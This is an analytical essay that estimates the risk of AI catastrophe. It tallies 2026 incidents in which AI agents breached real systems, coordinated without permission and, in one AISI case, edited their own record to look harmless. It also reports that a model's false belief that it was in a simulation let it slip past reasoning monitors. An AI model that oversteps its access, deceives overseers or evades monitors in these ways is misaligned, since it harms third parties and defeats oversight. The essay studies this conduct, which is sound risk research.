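| Incident | First action | Operator noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's evaluation | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 8 days |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April, for the earliest | 24 July | About three months |
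| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | About seven months |

The companies took even longer to tell the victims. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police nine days after finding the tip. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents breached a government health portal, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, according to TechRadar.

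Delays like these make recent counts too low. In Manifold's list, the median time from an agent's first harmful action to public disclosure was 70 days. Suppose that incidents happen at a steady rate and that delays follow an exponential distribution with this median, so the average delay θ is 101 days. A count covering the past T days then misses a share of

(θ/T) × (1 − e^(−T/θ))

of the incidents that companies will eventually disclose. For the past year, this is about 27%. For the past 90 days it is about two-thirds, so a steady rate of incidents would look like a recent fall. The true median is probably longer than 70 days, because the list can't include incidents that nobody has disclosed yet.

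Some incidents may never be counted. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had not noticed the break-ins, so victims can't be relied on to report what operators miss. Many companies keep security logs for only 90 days, so the evidence may be gone by the time somebody tells them to look. Operators may also choose not to disclose what they know. OpenAI said nothing publicly about agents that had hijacked a German-language wiki until a news agency revealed the hijacking, according to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

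The incidents missing from the record may not be the minor ones, as they usually are with road accidents. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after a run, would have caught the three incidents from July. They would have missed the Mythos 5 run, which Anthropic considers the most worrying, because the model kept writing that everything around it was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. A monitor that relies on an agent's account of its situation will tend to miss the runs in which that account is wrong.

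### Which findings fit which case

| Finding | Which case predicted it |
|---|---|
| People left internet access open by mistake | Continuity |
| Operators took weeks or months to notice | Continuity |
| Agents pursued a task across limits they had evidence of | A break with the past |
| Agents worked together without permission | A break with the past |
| Agents did harm when their goal had no stated limits | Both |
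| Copies of one model failed in the same way | Both |

The misconfiguration would fit easily among older accidents. Anthropic and its contractor each misunderstood what the other had set up, and nobody checked, much as nobody checked Knight Capital's eighth server. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for weaker models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Accident researchers would call this practical drift. The late detection also has a precedent, since Knight's staff overlooked early warnings too.

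But an open connection does no harm if the program never looks for it. If Anthropic had run ordinary test scripts on the same machines, the mistake would probably have gone unnoticed for years and hurt no one. The three agencies now advise companies to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". As Anthropic believes, closing the connection would have prevented its incidents, but OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that was meant to be closed.

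It is harder to establish how far the agents knowingly crossed limits. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values, because Claude had apparently believed the real internet was part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

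The change followed experiments in which researchers restarted the models partway through the recorded runs and altered the evidence they saw. Adding clues that the attack was unauthorised made Opus 4.7 much less likely to proceed. Stronger signs that it was on the real internet made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it carried on in much the same way and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Clearer instructions, a traditional remedy, might therefore have prevented the Opus incident. The Mythos 5 result is better evidence that AI agents differ from earlier automation, because no earlier machine in the automation record discounted evidence against continuing its task.

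The fact that the research model stopped is less reassuring than it first appeared, because it usually continued attacking when researchers restarted it from earlier points in the run.

Coordination between agents is also absent from the older record. Trading algorithms affected each other in 2010, but only through prices and orders. The agents in the Hugging Face attack sent each other messages and files, and one of AISI's agents left instructions for others to use. Anthropic found that the agents in all four of its incidents worked alone, so coordination is possible but not typical.

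Both cases predicted that a goal without limits would cause trouble. None of Anthropic's four exercises listed which systems were off limits. That omission fits both Leveson's account of controllers without safety limits and Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's examples of badly chosen rewards. The repeated attack by four runs of Opus 4.7 likewise fits both the worry about identical copies and the experience of the 737 MAX. These findings can't help anyone choose between the two cases, though they may change an estimate of how often incidents happen.

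The evidence on hidden aims is mixed. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal anything, which counts against the more alarming predictions, at least for these models. In AISI's worst case, however, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone publicly challenged its malicious code, and it considered continuing under a new identity. AISI still attributes the deception to the task, and can't say when the agent understood that it was acting on real people.

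In several of these incidents, the agent treated the real world as a test and behaved badly. Mythos 5 saw that the computers it reached were correctly dated 2026 and took this as proof that someone had staged them. This pattern fits neither case well, since people who expect a break with the past worry that an AI system will recognise a test and behave well until it is over. It also makes safety tests harder to interpret. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Their 30% rate could therefore be too high for real use, where the same models might stop. It could also be about right, if they would convince themselves that a real system was fake.

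## Combining the evidence into an estimate

Someone who is unsure whether the automation record applies to AI agents can still estimate the risk of catastrophe. They can work out the probability if the record applies and the probability if it doesn't, then average the two, weighting each by how likely that case is.

### Averaging over both cases

Let w be the probability that the reference class holds, meaning that AI agents cause catastrophes about as often as the record suggests. Let p₁ be the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe if the class holds, and p₂ the yearly probability if it fails. The overall probability is

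P = w·p₁ + (1 − w)·p₂.

Suppose that w is 0.9, p₁ is 0.0001 and p₂ is 0.1 (all invented). Then P is 0.00009 + 0.01, or about 1%. About 99% of that risk comes from the possibility that the historical record doesn't apply, even though that possibility has a probability of only 10%.

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) used the same formula to correct extremely low estimates of disaster risk in scientific reports. Such an estimate is the probability of disaster if the report's argument is sound. Suppose a report's estimate is one in a billion, the chance that its argument is flawed is one in 1,000, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also one in 1,000. The overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate.

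Flawed arguments are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the top ones do. Another study they cite found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, mostly from rounding and copying.

"Probing the Improbable" divides an argument into a theory, a model and a calculation, all of which have to be adequate. For the automation record, the theory is that accident rates carry over from older machines to AI agents. The model might be a constant accident rate or a power law, and the calculation is the arithmetic. If the theory and the model each have a 95% chance of being adequate and the arithmetic has a 99.9% chance of being right, then w, the probability that the whole argument is sound, is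 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.999, or about 0.9.

Ord and colleagues accept that doubt about an argument could in principle lower a risk estimate as easily as raise it, but point out that when an argument puts the risk close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. The reverse holds when an argument puts the risk close to one, so someone whose theory of AI implies a 99% chance of catastrophe should lower their estimate by averaging in the chance that the theory is wrong.

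Others have applied this reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth. One physicist spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰ for such a disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) argues that the upper limit on the risk depends mostly on the chance of an error in the safety assessment, perhaps one in 10 or one in 100. This is correct, but the upper limit shouldn't be used as the estimate, because a flawed assessment doesn't make a disaster certain. In the AI example, using the upper limit would give a risk of 10% instead of 1%.

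### Updating on the agent incidents

New evidence changes w through Bayes' rule. At w = 0.9, the odds that the class holds are 9 to 1. If the agent incidents of 2026 were five times as likely in a world where the class fails as in one where it holds, the odds become 9 to 5, w falls to 9/14 (about 0.64), and P rises to about 3.6%.

The table changes one input at a time and applies the same factor of five.

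| Inputs | P before the incidents | P after |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0.9, p₁ = 0.0001, p₂ = 0.1 | 1.0% | 3.6% |
| p₁ a hundred times lower | 1.0% | 3.6% |
| p₁ ten times higher | 1.1% | 3.6% |
| p₂ ten times lower | 0.11% | 0.36% |
| w = 0.99 | 0.11% | 0.49% |
| w = 0.5 | 5.0% | 8.3% |

p₁ differs by a factor of a thousand between the second and third rows, but the result barely changes. A better count of robot deaths or false missile alarms would improve only the estimate of p₁. With w at 0.9 and p₂ at 0.1, the historical rate p₁ would account for more than half of the risk only if it were above 1.1% a year.

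The factor of five is also a judgment. A factor of two would give a P of 1.8%, and a factor of twenty would give 6.9%. Assigning a factor to each finding and multiplying the factors would overstate the evidence, because many of the findings come from the same few evaluations and the same models. Some findings, such as the late detection, also fit the older record well.

The incidents can also change p₂. Anthropic found that its agents had pursued no goals beyond the assigned task, which makes some of the worst scenarios less likely for those models. If the estimator therefore lowered p₂ from 10% to 2.8%, P would return to 1%, even with w at 0.64.

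Compounding a yearly P as if the years were independent also overstates the risk over longer periods, because the class either holds in all of those years or fails in all of them. There is a 90% chance that it holds, in which case the fifty-year risk is 0.5%, and a 10% chance that it fails, in which case a catastrophe is almost certain within the fifty years. The total fifty-year risk is therefore about 10%, while compounding a yearly 1% would give 40%.

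Safe years would also count as evidence. If the systems stayed the same, ten safe years would raise w to 0.96 and lower P to 0.4%. But the systems will change, so a safe year with today's agents is weaker evidence about agents ten years from now.

### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

We can't estimate p₂ from the automation record, because p₂ applies to the case in which that record is no guide. We might get it from other historical frequencies, such as those Freitas-Groff collected to estimate the probability of human extinction caused by superhuman AI.

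| Reference class | Range over fifty years | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Other possible causes of extinction, such as asteroids and biological attacks | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Existing AI systems | 0 to 0.104% | 0.07% |
| Serious defects in products | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Newly intelligent or invasive species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |

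He gives the most weight to the species class, then to other causes of extinction, and much less to the rest. Industrial robots, autopilots and missile warning systems have no class of their own. The closest classes are existing AI systems and product defects, which he considers the two least informative about extinction.

The ranges are wide because the reference class problem also arises within each class. For example, the same extinctions give different figures depending on whether the class is humans, great apes or all primates. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out shortly after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff knows of no other great ape that caused extinctions, so averaging over the eight great ape species reduces the figure to 6%. Averaging over about 450 primate species reduces it to 0.1%.

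For inventions he uses the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior and treats each threatening invention that did not cause extinction as a safe trial. This gives 5% if he counts broad categories of invention (which implies about nine) and 0.6% if he counts inventions one by one (which implies about 80). He regards even these figures as closer to upper bounds, because they leave out everything else people know about human survival.

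His overall fifty-year average is 3.75% with the arithmetic mean and 0.03% with the geometric mean, a difference of more than a hundredfold. The largest values dominate an arithmetic mean, while in a geometric mean a tenfold increase and a tenfold decrease count equally. If the classes are rival descriptions of AI and only one is right, the arithmetic mean is the better choice because it follows the same logic as the formula for P. The weights are still a matter of judgment, and such choices are why his estimates of the probability of extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

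Freitas-Groff also estimates that superhuman AI would control between 5% and 60% of humanity's resources. This range can't be used as the chance of losing control, because people might still direct the AI. He expects the risk of permanent disempowerment or extinction to lie between the two sets of figures.

### An error in the AI incident figures

In the row for existing AI systems, Freitas-Groff's summary lists a maximum of 0.104% and a geometric mean of 0.139%. These figures can't both describe the same set of values, because a mean can't exceed the largest value in the set.

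His full tables explain the discrepancy. He took deaths from a database of AI incidents and fitted three kinds of statistical distribution to them, using several definitions of who counted as a victim. Nine of the twelve fits gave a zero yearly chance that AI would kill 8 billion people. The other three, all power laws, gave 0.0023%, 0.0046% and 0.0104%. The largest of these amounts to about 0.52% over fifty years. The 0.104% in the summary is the ten-year maximum, which he appears to have repeated in the fifty-year row by mistake.

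The listed geometric mean is also higher than the arithmetic mean of 0.07%, which can't happen when both use the same numbers. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced the nine zeros in the geometric mean with the smallest positive result, but kept them in the arithmetic mean. If both means use the replacements, the arithmetic mean is 0.16%, the geometric mean is 0.14% and the maximum is 0.52%.

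The correction hardly changes his overall result, because he gives this class little weight. The larger problem is that the positive results come entirely from the power laws, which have no maximum. He notes that none of the twelve distributions passes a test of fit and that there have been too few deaths to extrapolate from. Estimators shouldn't take a value for p₂ from this row, even after the correction.

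### The historical rate of catastrophes

Jacob Steinhardt's *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* provides a cross-check that doesn't depend on data about machines. Steinhardt, an AI researcher, found 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade. That is a rate of about 2% a year, or between 1% and 4% allowing for chance variation. He puts the rate of events that kill at least 10% of humanity at 0.2% a year. He thinks records of earlier centuries omit some events.

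All 11 events were wars, famines or epidemics. None was an accident with a new technology, although people developed many technologies in those five centuries. Steinhardt concludes that the mere presence of a new technology can't justify an estimate far above the historical rate.

By his figures, a P of 1% would mean that AI alone causes catastrophes about half as often as all wars, famines and epidemics have. After the update to 3.6%, AI would cause them nearly twice as often as everything else combined. Either number could still be right, since nobody had AI agents before, but anyone who proposes such a rate should be able to explain why AI is so much more dangerous than a typical century of wars and disease.

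Steinhardt sees a reason to go above the historical rate. Most past catastrophes came from things that start out large or can grow large, such as diseases, which copy themselves, and armies, which coordinate. AI can copy itself and may learn to coordinate. He puts the historical chance of an event that kills 10% of humanity at 5% over 25 years, and expects AI to add another 10 percentage points. The addition is his own judgment, but he bases it on the features AI shares with the causes of past catastrophes, which are more informative than whether AI counts as a technology.

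His data also show why extrapolation from smaller events needs care. Among events that killed at least 1% of humanity, frequency is inversely proportional to severity. Extending that relationship down to 0.1% predicts an event every five years, but the records show one about every twelve. Fitting the same relationship to the smaller events and extending it upwards would therefore have underestimated the number of catastrophes by more than half.

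### The argument against using any number

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this procedure as a basis for policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability only with past frequencies, a reliable theory, or a good track record. They rule out past frequencies because animal extinctions and past accidents provide no evidence about whether people will build superhuman AI or lose control of it. They also argue that no reliable theory of AI extinction risk exists. Asteroids are the exception among extinction risks, because physics relates an asteroid's size to how often one that size hits the Earth and how much damage it does.

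Narayanan and Kapoor's most original argument is about track records. They compare a forecaster who always knows the exact probability of an event with one who is just as good but never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that the first would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to have a 95% chance of scoring better. Nobody has made that many forecasts, so success at forecasting elections can't show whether a forecaster's 1% for AI extinction should be one in a million.

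They also argue that no model can estimate the probability that the model itself is wrong. If so, w will always be a guess. They think that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a guess doesn't provide one. They oppose restricting AI development and favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

A reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a good policy should also work if the risk is high. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), published before the essay, makes a related point about the Challenger space shuttle, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to draw on. When people can't avoid a choice, and doing nothing is one of the options, they have to work with rough and disputed probabilities.

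Another response is to keep using numbers but report a range instead of a single estimate. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that AI risk involves ignorance more than randomness. Its example is a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6, and a decision-maker should hear both figures. For the mixture, an estimator might put w between 0.6 and 0.9. With the original p₁ and p₂, P is then between 1% and 4%.

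Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should quote the 1% as if it were a measurement. Their argument is weaker as an objection to using the formula to find out what a decision depends on. Their advice to choose policies that suit a range of estimates requires some idea of the range.

### Forecasters who disagree

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, while the sceptics were mainly superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections. The Institute reports that the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

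In the mixture, such a gap could arise from different values of w. If both groups agreed that the risk by 2100 is 0.01% when history is a good guide and 50% when it isn't, the concerned group's answer would imply a w of 0.6, and the sceptics' answer a w of 0.998. The gap could equally come from different views of p₂, and we can't tell from the two totals alone which explanation is right.

Some evidence suggests that base rates were part of the dispute. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. Someone who thinks the world usually changes slowly will give more weight to historical frequencies on any subject. For some sceptics, part of the disagreement was about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that they saw a real chance of catastrophe within the next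 1,000 years.

Shared evidence would not quickly bring the groups' estimates together. If both groups accepted that the 2026 incidents were five times as likely if the reference class fails as if it holds, the concerned group's estimate would rise from 20% to 38%, and the sceptics' from 0.12% to about 0.55%. The concerned group's estimate would still be about 70 times the sceptics'. In practice, the groups might also disagree about the factor of five.

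### Fault trees and risk matrices

Engineers who lack accident data for a whole system often build a fault tree. They start with the accident and work backwards to the failures that could cause it. If the accident requires several independent failures together, they multiply the probabilities of those failures. If any one failure is enough and each is rare, they can add the probabilities to get an approximate total.

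Suppose a company loses its customer records if an AI agent deletes them and the backup also fails. The agent might delete them because it misreads an instruction or because someone gave it the wrong permissions, and each of these has a 1% chance of happening per year. The chance of deletion is about 2% a year. If one backup in 50 fails, the chance of losing the records is about 0.04% a year.

Older records of backups and permission mistakes could supply some of these rates. A tree for an AI catastrophe would need other probabilities that the historical record has no data on, such as the chance that an agent resists shutdown.

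A fault tree also leaves out whatever its builders didn't think of. Suppose a tree gives a risk of one in a million a year, but there is a 5% chance that it omits an important route to an accident, in which case the risk is one in 1,000 a year. The overall risk is then about 51 in a million a year, roughly fifty times the tree's estimate. Estimates from fault trees therefore need the same correction as any other argument that concludes a risk is very small.

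*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* uses a simpler method, a risk matrix, which sorts hazards by how likely they are and how much harm they would do, usually to the nearest power of ten. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the review, but the views are those of its author, who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil. The author writes that the highest risk oil and gas companies routinely accept from a single source is roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death.

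The author has no historical frequency for extinction caused by AI, so uses a probability of 5–10% from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. This puts AI far outside the range any mature industry would accept. But the matrix adds no evidence about that probability, so AI's position on the matrix is only as reliable as the survey. The author also acknowledges that the survey figure covers a whole field, while industrial limits usually apply to a single hazard in one year.

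Two of the review's other ideas are more useful to an estimator. The review distinguishes evident failures, which operators notice in ordinary use, from hidden ones, which they discover only in an emergency. A flat spare tyre is a hidden failure, and so was Knight Capital's loss limit, which wasn't connected to anything. Hidden failures rarely appear in accident records until an emergency exposes them. The author worries that training AI systems to pass safety tests could turn evident failures into hidden ones.

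The MIRI review also distinguishes inherent risk, which exists before anyone takes precautions, from residual risk, which remains afterwards. In the mixture, a precaution that cuts p₁ by 90% without changing p₂ leaves P at 1.0%, while one that halves p₂ without changing p₁ cuts P to 0.5%. Precautions that work only against familiar kinds of accident can therefore look effective in the historical data but make almost no difference to the estimated risk of catastrophe.

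### Judging a published estimate

A reader can check most published estimates of AI risk without redoing the calculation.

| Question to ask | An example of why it matters |
|---|---|
| What harm does the estimate cover, and over what period? | Freitas-Groff estimates extinction by 2070, while Steinhardt gives a yearly rate for the death of 1% of humanity |
| What is the unit of exposure? | Patriot's error rate in 2003 was 3,700 times higher per engagement than per flight |
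| How does it get from small accidents to a catastrophe? | Only the power laws gave AI incidents any yearly chance of killing everyone |
| What if the reference class fails? | That case can supply 99% of the risk |
| What does it treat as independent? | The same yearly risks gave 10% or 40% over fifty years |
| Which precautions does it assume? | Residual risk can be many times lower than inherent risk |
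| Are the figures consistent with each other? | An average can't exceed the maximum |
| What evidence would change it, and by how much? | A factor of five raised 1% to 3.6% |

An estimate that comes with no answers to these questions is only an opinion expressed as a number. Freitas-Groff's work contains an error, but it does well by this standard because he published the tables that let other people find the error.

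### Uses that suit the record

The automation record is much more useful for accidents that are fairly common and limited in size. Suppose an insurer that covers companies against ordinary losses caused by AI agents expects 2% of customers to make a claim each year if older software is a good guide, and 10% if it isn't. With w at 0.9, the average is 2.8%. The case where older software is a poor guide now accounts for about a third of the risk instead of nearly all of it, so it is worth estimating the historical rate carefully.

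The insurer would also soon find out if it was wrong. With 1,000 independent customers, it should expect about 20 claims in the first year if the reference class applies and about 100 if it doesn't. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a difference that large, and the insurer could change its prices the following year.

An insurer can use past claims to help set the price of each policy, but it would still have to limit its total losses, because many of its customers may rent the same AI model. A cap of $1 million per customer protects it against one bad accident, but a fault in a model that 1,000 customers use could cost it $1 billion. The number of customers who share a model should therefore determine how many policies the insurer sells.

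Companies can use the record to plan their own safeguards in the same way. Knight Capital lost roughly $10 million for each minute that its router sent unwanted orders. A trading firm of similar size that could survive a $50 million loss would need a control that stops a faulty AI agent within about five minutes. The control would help whether the fault came from old code or from something the agent had learned.
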